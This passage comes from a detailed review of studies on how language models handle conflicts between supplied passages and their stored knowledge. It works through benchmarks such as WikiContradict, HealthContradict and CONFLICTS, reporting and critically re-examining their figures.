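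| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% |

A model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% even when tested with one, so the number of passages in the test was not the cause. These results support the 2021 study's finding that poor retrieval in training makes a model rely on memory, and suggest that the study's high ratios partly reflect its single-passage training.

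Chen and colleagues then made the passages disagree. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item contained the answer. When they replaced the answer with another name in a random half of these, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it gave the original 59% of the time and the substitute 15%. They conclude that the model uses its stored knowledge to break ties.

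Memory is only part of the explanation. On questions whose answers had not appeared in the question-answering training, the model almost never relied on memory when every passage was altered, with a ratio of 0.5%. But when half the passages were altered, the ratio was still 61.8%, compared with 70.9% for answers seen in training. The swapped names may be responsible, since some were absurd. For example, one swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. When the researchers instead swapped in an answer that was valid under another reading of the question, the ratio for unseen answers fell to 55.1%, close to an even split.

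The majority effect also has a limit, because some passages influence the model more than others. Chen and colleagues ranked the passages by how much attention the model gave them, a measure of each passage's influence on the answer. They kept the top three unchanged and replaced the name in all the others with a substitute. The model still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute 12%, although the substitute now appeared in most of the passages that contained an answer.

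### Why confidence barely falls

A reader who finds two answers in the evidence should become less sure of either. Chen and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer. When they altered half the answer passages on Natural Questions, confidence fell on only 49.7% of questions. This figure was almost the same when they altered a quarter or three quarters of the passages. On TriviaQA, with half the passages altered, confidence fell on 70.4% of questions.

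The researchers suggest that the model may not use all the passages, which fits its reliance on the top few. If those agree, a contradiction further down has little effect on the answer or its probability. Another of their experiments points to a second reason. They negated the sentences containing the answer, so that one passage now said the Bills "did not win" their division in 1995. Even with every such sentence negated across 100 passages, the model gave the original answer 71% of the time. It seems to pick out a name or date of the right type regardless of what the sentence asserts, and a model that does this is unlikely to detect a disagreement.

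Training a separate program to detect conflicts helped only with the kind of conflict used in training. A detector trained on swapped names was 98.6% accurate on new swaps, but only 13.6% accurate on conflicts between passages that answered different readings of an ambiguous question.

Later models react to contradiction, but not consistently. Han and colleagues found that adding an incorrect document to a correct one lowered average confidence by only 0.05 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is certainty. When they put a correct document in front of an incorrect one, four of the six models became more confident. In *Hidden Commitment*, conflicting documents pushed the model's internal state further towards one side than agreeing documents did. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given contradictory information overwhelmingly present a single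 answer.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested models on real web pages about disputed questions. The models flagged the contradiction about 90% of the time when tested directly on detection, so failure to detect the conflict does not fully explain their confident answers. A confident answer therefore gives a user little indication of whether the sources agreed.

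### Bias or reasonable agreement

In psychology, confirmation bias means favouring evidence because it fits what one already believes. A model that prefers the passage matching its memory does not necessarily show this bias. If its memory and one passage give the same answer, and a second passage gives another, then two sources support the first answer and one supports the second. Choosing the first answer is sensible provided that the model's memory is reliable and independent of the passage that agrees with it.

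The accuracy of these models' stored answers varied greatly. Before filtering, Llama2-7B's closed-book answers on PopQA were right only 24.1% of the time, less than half as often as GPT-4's. Llama2-7B still kept its stored answer in 58.4% of decided cases, so its agreement with memory was weak evidence that an answer was correct, unless the filters removed most of its errors. In *CONFLICTBANK*, every stored answer was correct, so keeping it gave the right answer.

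The assumption that the supporting passage is independent of the model's memory is harder to defend. In the 2023 study, the model had written that passage itself, so its agreement with the model's memory added no new evidence. Nothing in the prompt indicated this, and a reader in the model's position could reasonably have taken the passage for an outside source. Real search results raise a similar problem, because a page that agrees with the model may have been in its training data.

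Tests of repetition suggest that models give little weight to whether documents are independent of each other. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 69.8% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models showed the same pattern. The advantage of paraphrases was smaller when documents on both sides were present from the start.

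Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of repetition separately from that of a true majority. They used facts about invented people and places, so the 13 open models they tested had no stored answers. Each prompt contained a table of facts from a government body and a contradicting table from social media. Showing the social media table twice, under two different users' names, moved the models' preference towards it by 33.9 percentage points on average. Showing it twice under the same name moved it by 30.0 points, and showing it once under both names moved it by only 6.2 points. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many users it was attributed to. Repetition may also explain some of the apparent preference for the majority in the 2023 results.

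Models may also favour a passage because of where it came from. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) describes tests in which a model-written passage competed with a retrieved one and the model's closed-book answer matched neither, so agreement with memory cannot explain a preference for either passage. Even when only the retrieved passage was correct, GPT-3.5 followed its own passage on 67.8% of Natural Questions items and the retrieved one on 12.9%. Models also usually favoured their own writing over that of other models.

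In the one-against-one test by Xie and colleagues, seven of the eight models were given a supporting passage they had written themselves and a contradicting passage written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT, the eighth model, wrote both of its passages and had the lowest ratio on PopQA, at 43.0%. One model is weak evidence, but the apparent tendency to stick with memorized answers could partly be a preference for familiar wording. Having a different model write the supporting passages would test this.

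## How WikiContradict was built and what it found

Xie and colleagues and Su and colleagues had language models write their contradicting passages, whereas *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) uses contradictions that were already in Wikipedia. It also has a different purpose. It is designed to test whether a model gives a complete picture of a disagreement between two passages rather than choosing one answer. A model that readily adopts what a passage states can still do badly on this test.

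### From an editor's tag to a test question

Wikipedia editors flag problems by placing tags in an article's source text. In February 2024, Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with one of three tags. "Inconsistent" and "self-contradictory" mark statements that disagree within an article, and "contradict-other" marks a disagreement between two articles. Their conference slides give an example from the article on the liqueur Chartreuse, which an editor tagged in April 2022 with the reason "Contradictory number of monks". Developers usually remove these tags when they prepare Wikipedia as training data, so a model may learn both statements without the warning.

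The researchers examined 261 tags. For each one, an annotator read the article and the editor's comment, and if necessary the edit history and discussion page, to decide whether the contradiction was real. They accepted 130 tags. For each of these, the annotator copied the two conflicting statements into separate passages and edited them lightly so that each made sense alone, for instance by replacing "She" with a name. The annotator then wrote at least one question with a different answer in each passage. This took about 30 minutes per tag.

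The 130 tags produced 253 questions, nearly two each. Many questions are therefore based on the same contradiction as another question, so the benchmark has fewer than 253 independent cases.

The Chartreuse question asks how many monks know the secret recipe. One passage gives three and the other gives two. This is an explicit contradiction, visible on the surface. An implicit contradiction appears only after a step of reasoning, as in the question of how many people survived the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*. The first passage gives 761 survivors. The second gives no number of survivors, but reports that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard were killed:

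1,959 − 1,195 = 764 survivors

A model has to do this subtraction before it can notice that the passages disagree. (They also disagree about how many people were aboard. The first lists 1,266 passengers and 696 crew, which makes 1,962.)

Of the 253 questions, 161 (64%) involve explicit contradictions and 92 (36%) implicit ones. A yes-or-no answer is required by 133 questions, and the other 120 (47%) ask for specific information, such as a date or a number. The text of the preprint by Hou and colleagues puts this second group at about 61%, and the final conference version repeats that figure, but 47% is almost certainly right because the two counts add up to 253.

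Some contradictions are hard to split into two passages. For example, the text about the Mitta Mitta river refers to four small towns in its valley but apparently names only three. When annotators could not clearly separate the conflicting statements, they marked the two passages as the same.

### Five prompts and three grades

Each question goes to a model in five versions, which the researchers call templates. All five ask for a short answer:

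| Template | Text supplied | What the model should answer from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Its internal knowledge |
| 2 | First passage | The given context |
| 3 | Second passage | The given context |
| 4 | Both passages | The given context |
| 5 | Both passages | The whole context, "even if the answer contains contradictory information" |

When the model has both passages, its response is correct only if it gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and favours neither. It is partially correct if it gives only one of the answers, or gives both but prefers one. It is incorrect if it gives neither, or combines the two as if both could be true. With a single passage, a response is either correct or incorrect.

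The *WikiContradict* page from AIMS Lab, a research group at Stanford, shows answers from the five models the researchers tested. One question is about the maximum range of the Blaster, a flamethrower for use against carjackers, which is 5 metres in one passage and 2 metres in another. Llama-3-70B gave both figures and pointed out the discrepancy, which counts as correct. GPT-4 gave only 2 metres, which is partially correct. Mistral-7B mentioned both figures but argued that the actual range was 2 metres, which is also partially correct. On another question, Llama-2-70B wrote that Paul McCole was born on both 1 and 10 February 1972, which is incorrect because a person has only one date of birth.

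(The scores displayed on the page often do not fit these definitions. Llama-3-70B's answer about the flamethrower has a score of zero, for instance. The site may have paired the answers with grades from a different template.)

### Results with no passage or one passage

Two of the researchers graded each of 1,375 answers, which came from five models answering 55 questions with all five prompt templates. They then dropped seven questions whose contradictions were unclear, leaving 48 questions and 1,200 answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 depending on the template, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The list of kappa values numbers the templates from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. If each template number is one too low, the graders agreed least on answers to prompts with two passages, which are the hardest to grade.

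| Share of answers | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage: at least partially correct | 37.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| First passage only: correct | 92.7% | 97.6% | 87.8% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| Second passage only: correct | 82.9% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| Both passages, plain prompt: correct | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 6.3% |
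| Both passages, told to reflect conflict: correct | 20.8% | 14.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 10.4% |

Without a passage, the models gave at least one of Wikipedia's two answers on 37.5% to 60.4% of the questions. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' internal knowledge overlaps significantly with Wikipedia. The evidence is weak, because on a yes-or-no question one passage supports "yes" and the other "no", so any clear answer matches one of them. If the 48 questions have the same mix as the full set, a model could reach about 53% by guessing on the yes-or-no questions and getting everything else wrong. Mistral-7B scored lower, which suggests either that the sample has fewer such questions or that the model did not always give a clear answer.

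When given one passage, the models gave its answer in 82.9% to 97.6% of cases. All the reported percentages are possible with 41 questions but not with 48. For example, 34 out of 41 is 82.9% and 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. Hou and colleagues do not explain the missing seven. They may be questions whose two passages the annotators had marked as the same, since a single text that contradicts itself cannot be shown one side at a time.

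WikiContradict calls GPT-4 "stubborn" based on a difference of two questions, which could easily be chance. With the second passage, GPT-4 gave the passage's answer to 36 of 41 questions (87.8%), while Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B each did so for 38. WikiContradict says GPT-4 often relied on its internal knowledge instead of the passage. With the first passage, however, GPT-4 tied with Mixtral-8x7B for the best score. Across both single-passage tests, GPT-4 ranked third of the five models, with 76 correct answers out of 82, compared with 78 for Mixtral-8x7B, 77 for Llama-3-70B, 73 for Llama-2-70B and 72 for Mistral-7B.

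GPT-4's five wrong answers may still have come from memory. Checking this would require comparing each one with the answer the model gave without a passage, but the researchers report only totals.

### Results with both passages

Fully correct answers became rare once the prompt included both passages. With the plain prompt, the models gave between one (Mistral-7B) and five (Llama-3-70B) fully correct answers out of 48. Only 2.1% to 10.4% of answers were incorrect. Between 81.3% and 93.8% were partially correct, usually because the model gave one passage's answer and ignored the other passage.

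The plain prompt is only a request for a short answer based on the context, with no mention of disagreement, so a model might reasonably give a single answer. The last template is a fairer test because it includes an instruction to reflect the whole context, including any contradiction. With it, Llama-3-70B improved the most, from 10.4% to 43.8%. GPT-4 improved the least, from 6.3% (three questions) to 10.4% (five questions).

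Hou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's small gain is due to stubbornness, a preference for its memory, but the single-passage results give little support for this. GPT-4 may also have given more weight to brevity than to completeness. The prompt still asks for a "short answer" and a "concise response", and nearly all of GPT-4's answers on AIMS Lab's page are one sentence long.

The instruction to report contradictions helped mainly when they were explicit. Llama-3-70B's score on explicit contradictions rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit ones, which a model has to infer, for example by doing a subtraction, its score rose only from 5.9% to 17.6%, or from one question to three. (Hou and colleagues count 18 implicit questions in this sample, but their percentages fit 17.) GPT-4 scored 11.8% on implicit contradictions with either prompt.

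The researchers also reversed the order of the passages, still instructing the models to reflect contradictions. Four models' scores changed by less than six percentage points, while Llama-3-70B's rose from 43.8% to 54.2%. The researchers conclude that there is no position bias, but this holds only for how often the models report both answers. A model that always copied the answer from the first passage would switch answers when the order changed, yet be graded "partially correct" both times. The test therefore cannot rule out the order effects that Xie and colleagues found.

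All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini still often give overconfident answers when their sources conflict.

### Finding a contradiction when asked

A model that gives only one answer may have missed the contradiction, or detected it without mentioning it. To separate these possibilities, Hou and colleagues asked the models directly whether the two passages contained conflicting information that could lead to different answers. They also rewrote the passages by hand to remove the contradiction, then asked the same question about the consistent versions. One person graded each answer.

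| Model | Contradictory pairs: found the conflict | Consistent pairs: confirmed there was none | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.6% | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.1% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 66.7% | 51.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 76.6% | 12.8% | 44.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% | 83.3% | 43.8% |

WikiContradict reports that GPT-4 found around 88% of the contradictions but mentioned only about 10% when answering the question itself. This means it could usually detect a conflict even when its answer left it out. Naphade's later tests on web pages suggest the same.

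This detection rate overstates how well GPT-4 recognizes contradictions. GPT-4 correctly reported no conflict in only 43.8% of the consistent pairs, and in most of the others it invented a reason why the passages disagreed. Some of its success on the contradictory pairs must therefore come from a tendency to claim a conflict when asked about one.

A model that always claimed a conflict would score 100% on the contradictory pairs and 0% on the consistent ones, for an average of 50%. Only GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B are clearly above that. Llama-2-70B found most of the contradictions, but it usually claimed a conflict in the consistent pairs too. Mixtral-8x7B mostly did the opposite and denied that there was any conflict, which gave it the best score on the consistent pairs and the worst on the contradictory ones. (Its grades for the contradictory pairs add up to only 83%, so some of its answers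 are missing from the results.)

Two summary statements in WikiContradict do not match these numbers. WikiContradict says that every model was better at detecting contradictions than at answering the question correctly, but Mixtral-8x7B scored 4.2% at detection and 14.6% at answering. It also calls GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B the worst at recognising consistent passages, although Llama-2-70B was far worse.

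The rewritten passages also served as a control. Given two consistent passages, the models answered the original questions correctly 85.4% to 89.6% of the time. The low scores on contradictory pairs therefore come from the contradiction, or from the stricter definition of a correct answer that goes with it, and not from having to read a second passage.

### The automatic judge

Human grading is slow, so the researchers had Llama-3-70B grade answers to the last template, with eight worked examples in its prompt. On the 240 answers that humans had already graded, it identified 90.0% of the correct ones, but the humans agreed with only 72.6% of its "correct" grades. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 94.0% and 73.4%, but the researchers used Llama-3-70B for the full benchmark because its performance was close and its weights are openly available.

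Correct and incorrect answers can differ very little. In two of the worked examples, the judge should mark an answer correct if it says the oldest living person is "either 117 years old or 115 years old", but incorrect if it says she is both ages. The written instructions are less clear than the examples, because an answer that presents both possibilities fits the descriptions of both a correct and an incorrect answer.

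The judge overestimated Mistral-7B's accuracy the most, marking 39.6% of its answers correct, while human graders marked 20.8% correct. Mistral-7B often gives both answers and then explains why one of them is wrong, and the judge tended to miss the explanation. For the other four models, the judge's figure was within about two points of the human one.

The researchers then ran the judge on all 253 questions, with seven models:

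| Answers the judge marked correct | All questions | Explicit contradictions | Implicit contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.6% | 57.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 45.8% | 55.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.9% | 47.8% | 20.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.9% | 43.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.5% | 12.4% | 9.8% |
| Flan-UL2 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Mistral-7B probably ranked first because the judge overrated it, as Hou and colleagues warn. If the judge overrated it as much on the full set as on the sample, its true score would be about 27%, well below Llama-3-70B's. GPT-4's low rank is more reliable because the human graders also placed it last. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, which suggests that whether a model reports a disagreement depends on how it tends to answer, not just on its general ability.

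The sample of 48 questions may not represent the full set well. The judge marked 16.7% of Mixtral-8x7B's answers correct on the sample and 37.9% on all 253 questions. Llama-3-70B's figure barely changed, from 43.8% to 45.8%. The ranking of models could therefore depend on which questions the researchers chose for human grading.

Sun and colleagues found another weakness when they tested a judge of this kind, GPT-4o, on 50 of their own examples. Its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one example, the question was whether people can treat toothache at home. The passage stated that they can and recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the reference answer was "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. This bias probably affects WikiContradict less, since few of its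 passages are so absurd and its judge is given both of Wikipedia's answers as acceptable ones.

### Limits of the data

Hou and colleagues list several limits. The questions are all in English, and relying on editors' tags may favour certain kinds of contradiction. WikiContradict also covers only contradictions between texts, although some Wikipedia tags mark a mismatch between a text and an image.

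WikiContradict acknowledges that the proper way to handle a contradiction is an open question. Its grading treats both passages as equally credible because both come from Wikipedia, so a model that correctly worked out which passage was right, and gave only that answer, would get partial credit. An alternative would be to check each answer against other reliable sources and attach a level of confidence to it.

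Some of the reference answers are doubtful too. On the dataset's page, Hou and colleagues say some annotation error is inevitable. One question asks when Paul Fraisse became a director of the Institute of Psychology in Paris, and the accepted answers are 1952 and 1965. All five models on AIMS Lab's page gave 1961 as their main answer. According to several of their replies, he became sole director that year after sharing the post since 1952. 1961 is incorrect under the rules, but it looks like a sensible reading of the passages.

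The tags cover only a small part of Wikipedia's contradictions. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to search for contradictions of 700 randomly chosen facts, then checked its findings by hand. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, which would be tens of millions of facts. In their collection of inconsistencies, 54.7% were between numbers, and 42% of those were off by one. Editors who find contradictions by reading may well miss many of these.

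Semnani and colleagues also found that editors have since resolved many of the tagged contradictions in WikiContradict, which makes its labels less accurate. This is a serious problem for research on the current state of Wikipedia, but much less of one for testing how a model reads two passages, because the benchmark's stored passages still contradict each other. It could affect the test without a passage, though, since a model trained on the corrected article may have learned only one of the answers. They also object that WikiContradict has no set of facts thoroughly checked for contradictions. The hand-corrected passages only partly meet this need, because they cover just the 48 questions in the sample.

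### What the results can show about receptiveness

The single-passage results come closest to measuring receptiveness, but Hou and colleagues did not select questions based on what each model had already learned. A passage may have agreed with the model's stored answer, contradicted it, or covered something the model had never learned. Because the passages come from Wikipedia, a model may even have learned both answers in training. The 82.9% to 97.6% range includes all these cases.

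WikiContradict's results give a rough lower limit on how often a model follows a passage that contradicts its stored answer. Since the two passages in each pair disagree, a model with one definite stored answer must disagree with at least one of them. GPT-4 saw 41 pairs, one passage at a time, and failed to give the passage's answer six times out of 82. If it had a definite stored answer to all 41 questions, at least 41 of the passages contradicted those answers. Even if all six failures were among those 41, GPT-4 followed the other 35 (85%). The same calculation gives 76% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Mixtral-8x7B, the lowest and highest of the five models.

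These limits are high, but they assume that the model had a firm answer to every question. Many of the questions concern details such as the birth date of a little-known person, and a model probably has no firm answer to most of them. If GPT-4 had firm answers to only 15 of the 41 questions and all six failures were among those, the limit would fall to 60%. The prompts also told the models to answer from the given context, so a high score partly measures how well they follow instructions. The single-passage results are therefore consistent with high receptiveness but do not establish it.

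The two-passage results do not measure how readily a model accepts evidence that contradicts its memory. A model that gives only one passage's answer is following supplied text and receives partial credit, whether or not that answer agrees with its memory. GPT-4's 10.4% therefore does not show that it resists outside evidence, and Llama-3-70B's 43.8% does not show that it accepts such evidence more readily. The results also do not show whether models prefer the passage that matches their memory, because Hou and colleagues do not report which passage each model chose or compare that choice with its closed-book answer. Sun and colleagues had to establish which of the two answers matched each model's memory before they could use these questions to study context-memory conflict.

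## Later benchmarks drawn from real disagreements

WikiContradict uses real text, but it mainly tests how models handle two passages that contradict each other, rather than a real document that contradicts what they learned in training. Later studies cover both. Unlike the invented passages in earlier tests, real documents were not written to change a model's answer, and they often mention several possible answers, including outdated ones.

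### Wrong stored answers and true documents

Many tests of receptiveness use a false passage to contradict a correct answer the model has stored. But people who add documents to a prompt usually want to correct or extend what the model knows. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this more common case.

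The researchers took six existing question sets, including Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA, in which every question comes with a passage containing the answer. They first asked each question without the passage and kept only those the model got wrong. One program judged whether the model's answer meant the same as the correct one, and another removed answers that the passage supported. They then asked the remaining questions again with the passage. In one example, a model answered without the passage that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage, he caught cholera.

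| Average over six question sets | Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its wrong stored answer | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Gave the passage's correct answer | 77.0% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Gave some other wrong answer | 21.3% | 20.6% | 15.9% |

These averages correspond to memorization ratios of about 2% to 4%. The "other" group is large, but many of its answers were not really wrong. The researchers inspected 100 of Mixtral's answers in this group by hand and found that 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct but not included in the reference answer.

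Kortukov and colleagues found that models ignored contradictory documents much less often than Longpre and colleagues had found on Natural Questions and NewsQA. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that this behavior is not a significant practical problem.

Two features of the test favour low figures, however. The researchers tried 30 wordings of the prompt for each question set and chose the one that produced the most correct answers. For four of the six sets, that prompt told the model to answer "by extracting information directly from the context". They also did not check how firmly the models held their wrong answers, and a wrong answer to an obscure question is often a guess. All three models kept their answers most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, the two sets on which they did best from memory. GPT-3.5 did so on 12.0% of the remaining TriviaQA questions and 5.4% of the SearchQA ones, but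 on no more than 1.7% in any other set. A model that does well on a subject from memory is probably guessing less, so its mistakes there may be firmer beliefs, although differences between the sets' passages could also explain the pattern.

### When the passage mentions the stored answer

Failures were few, but they were more common when the passage mentioned the model's stored answer. For example, one passage reports that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. When asked for the main performer, a model whose stored answer was Beyoncé kept that answer. Depending on the question set, the stored answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the cases where Llama2-7B kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases.

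When the passage mentioned the stored answer, Llama2-7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep that answer. For GPT-3.5 the increase ranged from 2.4 to 21.4 points. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias and think it may help explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported.

Memory may not be the only cause, since someone who had never heard of any of these musicians could also misread the passage and answer Beyoncé. The researchers tested this by blanking out the start of the stored answer wherever it appeared in the passage. Llama2-7B then gave its stored answer slightly less often, but its accuracy barely changed (by between −0.6 and +0.3 points). On most of the affected questions, it switched from one wrong answer to another, which suggests that it had difficulty with these passages regardless.

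A second experiment gives stronger evidence of bias. The researchers left the passage unchanged and added the model's stored answer after it, labelled "Unrelated text", which a human reader would ignore. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama2-7B's rate of keeping its stored answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. GPT-3.5's rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.5% on SQuAD, but from 12.0% to 21.5% on TriviaQA. The researchers report no comparison with a different wrong name, so part of the effect may come from the models copying whichever name is closest to the question.

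Even so, a bare mention of the stored answer influences models far less than a whole passage arguing for it. Such a passage led the models in the 2023 study to keep the stored answer about half the time.

Mentions like these are common in real documents because a page that gives the current answer often gives earlier ones too. The researchers checked this with questions whose answers change over time. The model's stored answer appeared on the web page containing the current answer in 23% to 34% of cases, and 44% to 62% of those stored answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives the share of pages that contained a wrong stored answer, which was 10% to 21%.

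### True and false pages about health

Kortukov and colleagues used only documents that contained the right answer. *HealthContradict* also includes real web pages that give the wrong answer. Its questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight or whether mobile phones cause cancer, come from a public competition on health misinformation. For the competition, experts had settled each answer from scientific evidence, and assessors had judged which web pages supported it.

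The benchmark has 920 pairs of pages, one correct and one incorrect in each, but only 81 different questions. No page appears twice, and the average length is 2,347 words. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model could reach that score by always answering "no".

Each model answered with no page, with the correct page, with the incorrect page, and with both pages in each order. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" and, when it included a page, told the model to answer from the given context. The results for four of the eight models were:

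| Correct answers | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4o accepted true pages much more readily than false ones. It was wrong on 22.5% of the items without a page and on only 2.5% with the correct page, so it corrected at least 89% of its wrong answers, even if it had made all the remaining errors before. With the incorrect page, it was wrong on 35.5% of the items, so it gave up at most 46% of its right answers. GPT-4.1 mini was easier to mislead. By the same reasoning, it corrected at least 77% of its wrong answers and gave up between 47% and 72% of its right ones.

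A model that tended to answer "no" could look resistant to false pages, since most of them support "yes". This is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's result, because it was almost always right with the correct pages, about a quarter of which support "yes". It may have recognised the false claims, or the false pages may have been less clearly argued than a passage written by a language model. The test does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a single figure for receptiveness would not show whether a model was accepting corrections or errors.

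For two of the models, *HealthContradict* gives the failure rates directly. Llama-3.1-8B stayed wrong in 66.5% of cases when given a correct page, and an incorrect page misled it in 58.7% of the cases it had previously got right. For Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further medical training, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. (The paper's separate counts of changed answers imply slightly lower rates of being misled, about 52% and 29%.)

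*HealthContradict* attributes the larger of these failures to over-reliance on stored knowledge. But Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate with the correct page than with no page, and on 15.3% of the items it changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading a page that supported the right answer. Over-reliance on stored knowledge cannot explain those changes. The model probably had trouble identifying the conclusion of a long page, which would also explain many of the cases where it stayed wrong.

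With both pages in the prompt, GPT-4o was 13.4 points more accurate when the correct page came first. This stronger commercial model therefore also shows the order effects that Han and colleagues found in open models on the same pages.

### How often real sources disagree

Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The estimate is based on 23 confirmed contradictions out of 44 flagged by their search system, CLAIRE. It is a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

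History articles were among the worst, with a reported rate of 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for mathematics articles. Even the mathematics rate is above the overall estimate, so the topic rates probably come from a different selection of facts and are useful only for ranking topics.

Contradictions are more common across the web as a whole than within Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues also examined AmbigQA, a question set based on Wikipedia, and found that the answers to 4.0% of its questions contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for the AmbigQA questions that have only one reading. For about 25% of these questions, the top ten results suggested more than one answer. For instance, a search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album turned up 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

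The two percentages measure slightly different things. The Google study counted any two different answers as a conflict, even if they did not strictly contradict each other. Its dataset, QACC, has 1,510 questions, each annotated by only one person. When a researcher checked 50 of the judgements, agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (a kappa of 0.62). GPT-4o mini's answer exactly matched the reference answer for 42.5% of the test questions with conflicting results and 54.1% of those without. Questions with conflicting results may also be harder in other ways, so the conflict may not explain the whole gap.

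Some apparent conflicts arise only because different people or things share a name. WhoQA, the benchmark introduced in *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024), has 5,152 questions about such names. One is "What is George Washington's occupation?", and its supporting Wikipedia passages describe the American president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. GPT-3.5 answered 97.9% of the questions correctly when given one passage at a time, but it gave every required answer only 36.0% of the time when given all the passages together.

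That drop overstates how badly GPT-3.5 handled the conflict, because the grading counts a sensible request for clarification as a failure. The researchers reviewed up to 100 questions for which the model had given none of the answers. It had declined to answer 99% of them, often pointing out that several people had the same name and asking which one the user meant.

### Different disagreements need different answers

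WikiContradict's grading requires a model to report both answers and favour neither, which would be the wrong response to many real disagreements. If an old page gives one count of known planets outside the solar system and a new page gives a higher one, a good answer gives the newer count. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines five types of relation between sources and a suitable style of answer for each.

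The CONFLICTS benchmark has 458 queries from existing question sets, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Search snippets often leave out the context that explains a disagreement, so the researchers extracted the most relevant part of each full page, up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). Two annotators with linguistic training classified each query independently, then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

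| Relation between the sources | Queries | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarises the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the newest answer, and may mention older ones |
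| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

The researchers describe 65% of the queries as conflicting, but this includes queries with complementary information, where all the sources can be right. For example, public transport may be faster than driving in one city and slower in another. Only 182 queries (40%) have incompatible answers. Misinformation was very rare, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages low. The proportions depend on which queries the researchers selected, so they do not show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

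The basic prompt gave the query and search results and asked for an answer with citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer had the right style for its type, and its judgements matched human ones on 89 of 100 examples. The six systems tested answered in the right style between 59.4% (Gemma 3 27B) and 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on) of the time. The best result may be slightly too high, since the same model family did the judging.

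Most of these failures were not factual errors. On the 228 queries with a single right answer, the models included that answer about 87% to 92% of the time. They often went wrong by adding an outdated figure as if it were equally valid, or by presenting only one side of a real debate. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning show where it had most difficulty:

| Answers in the right style | Basic prompt | Model first identifies the type | Prompt states the correct type |
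|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
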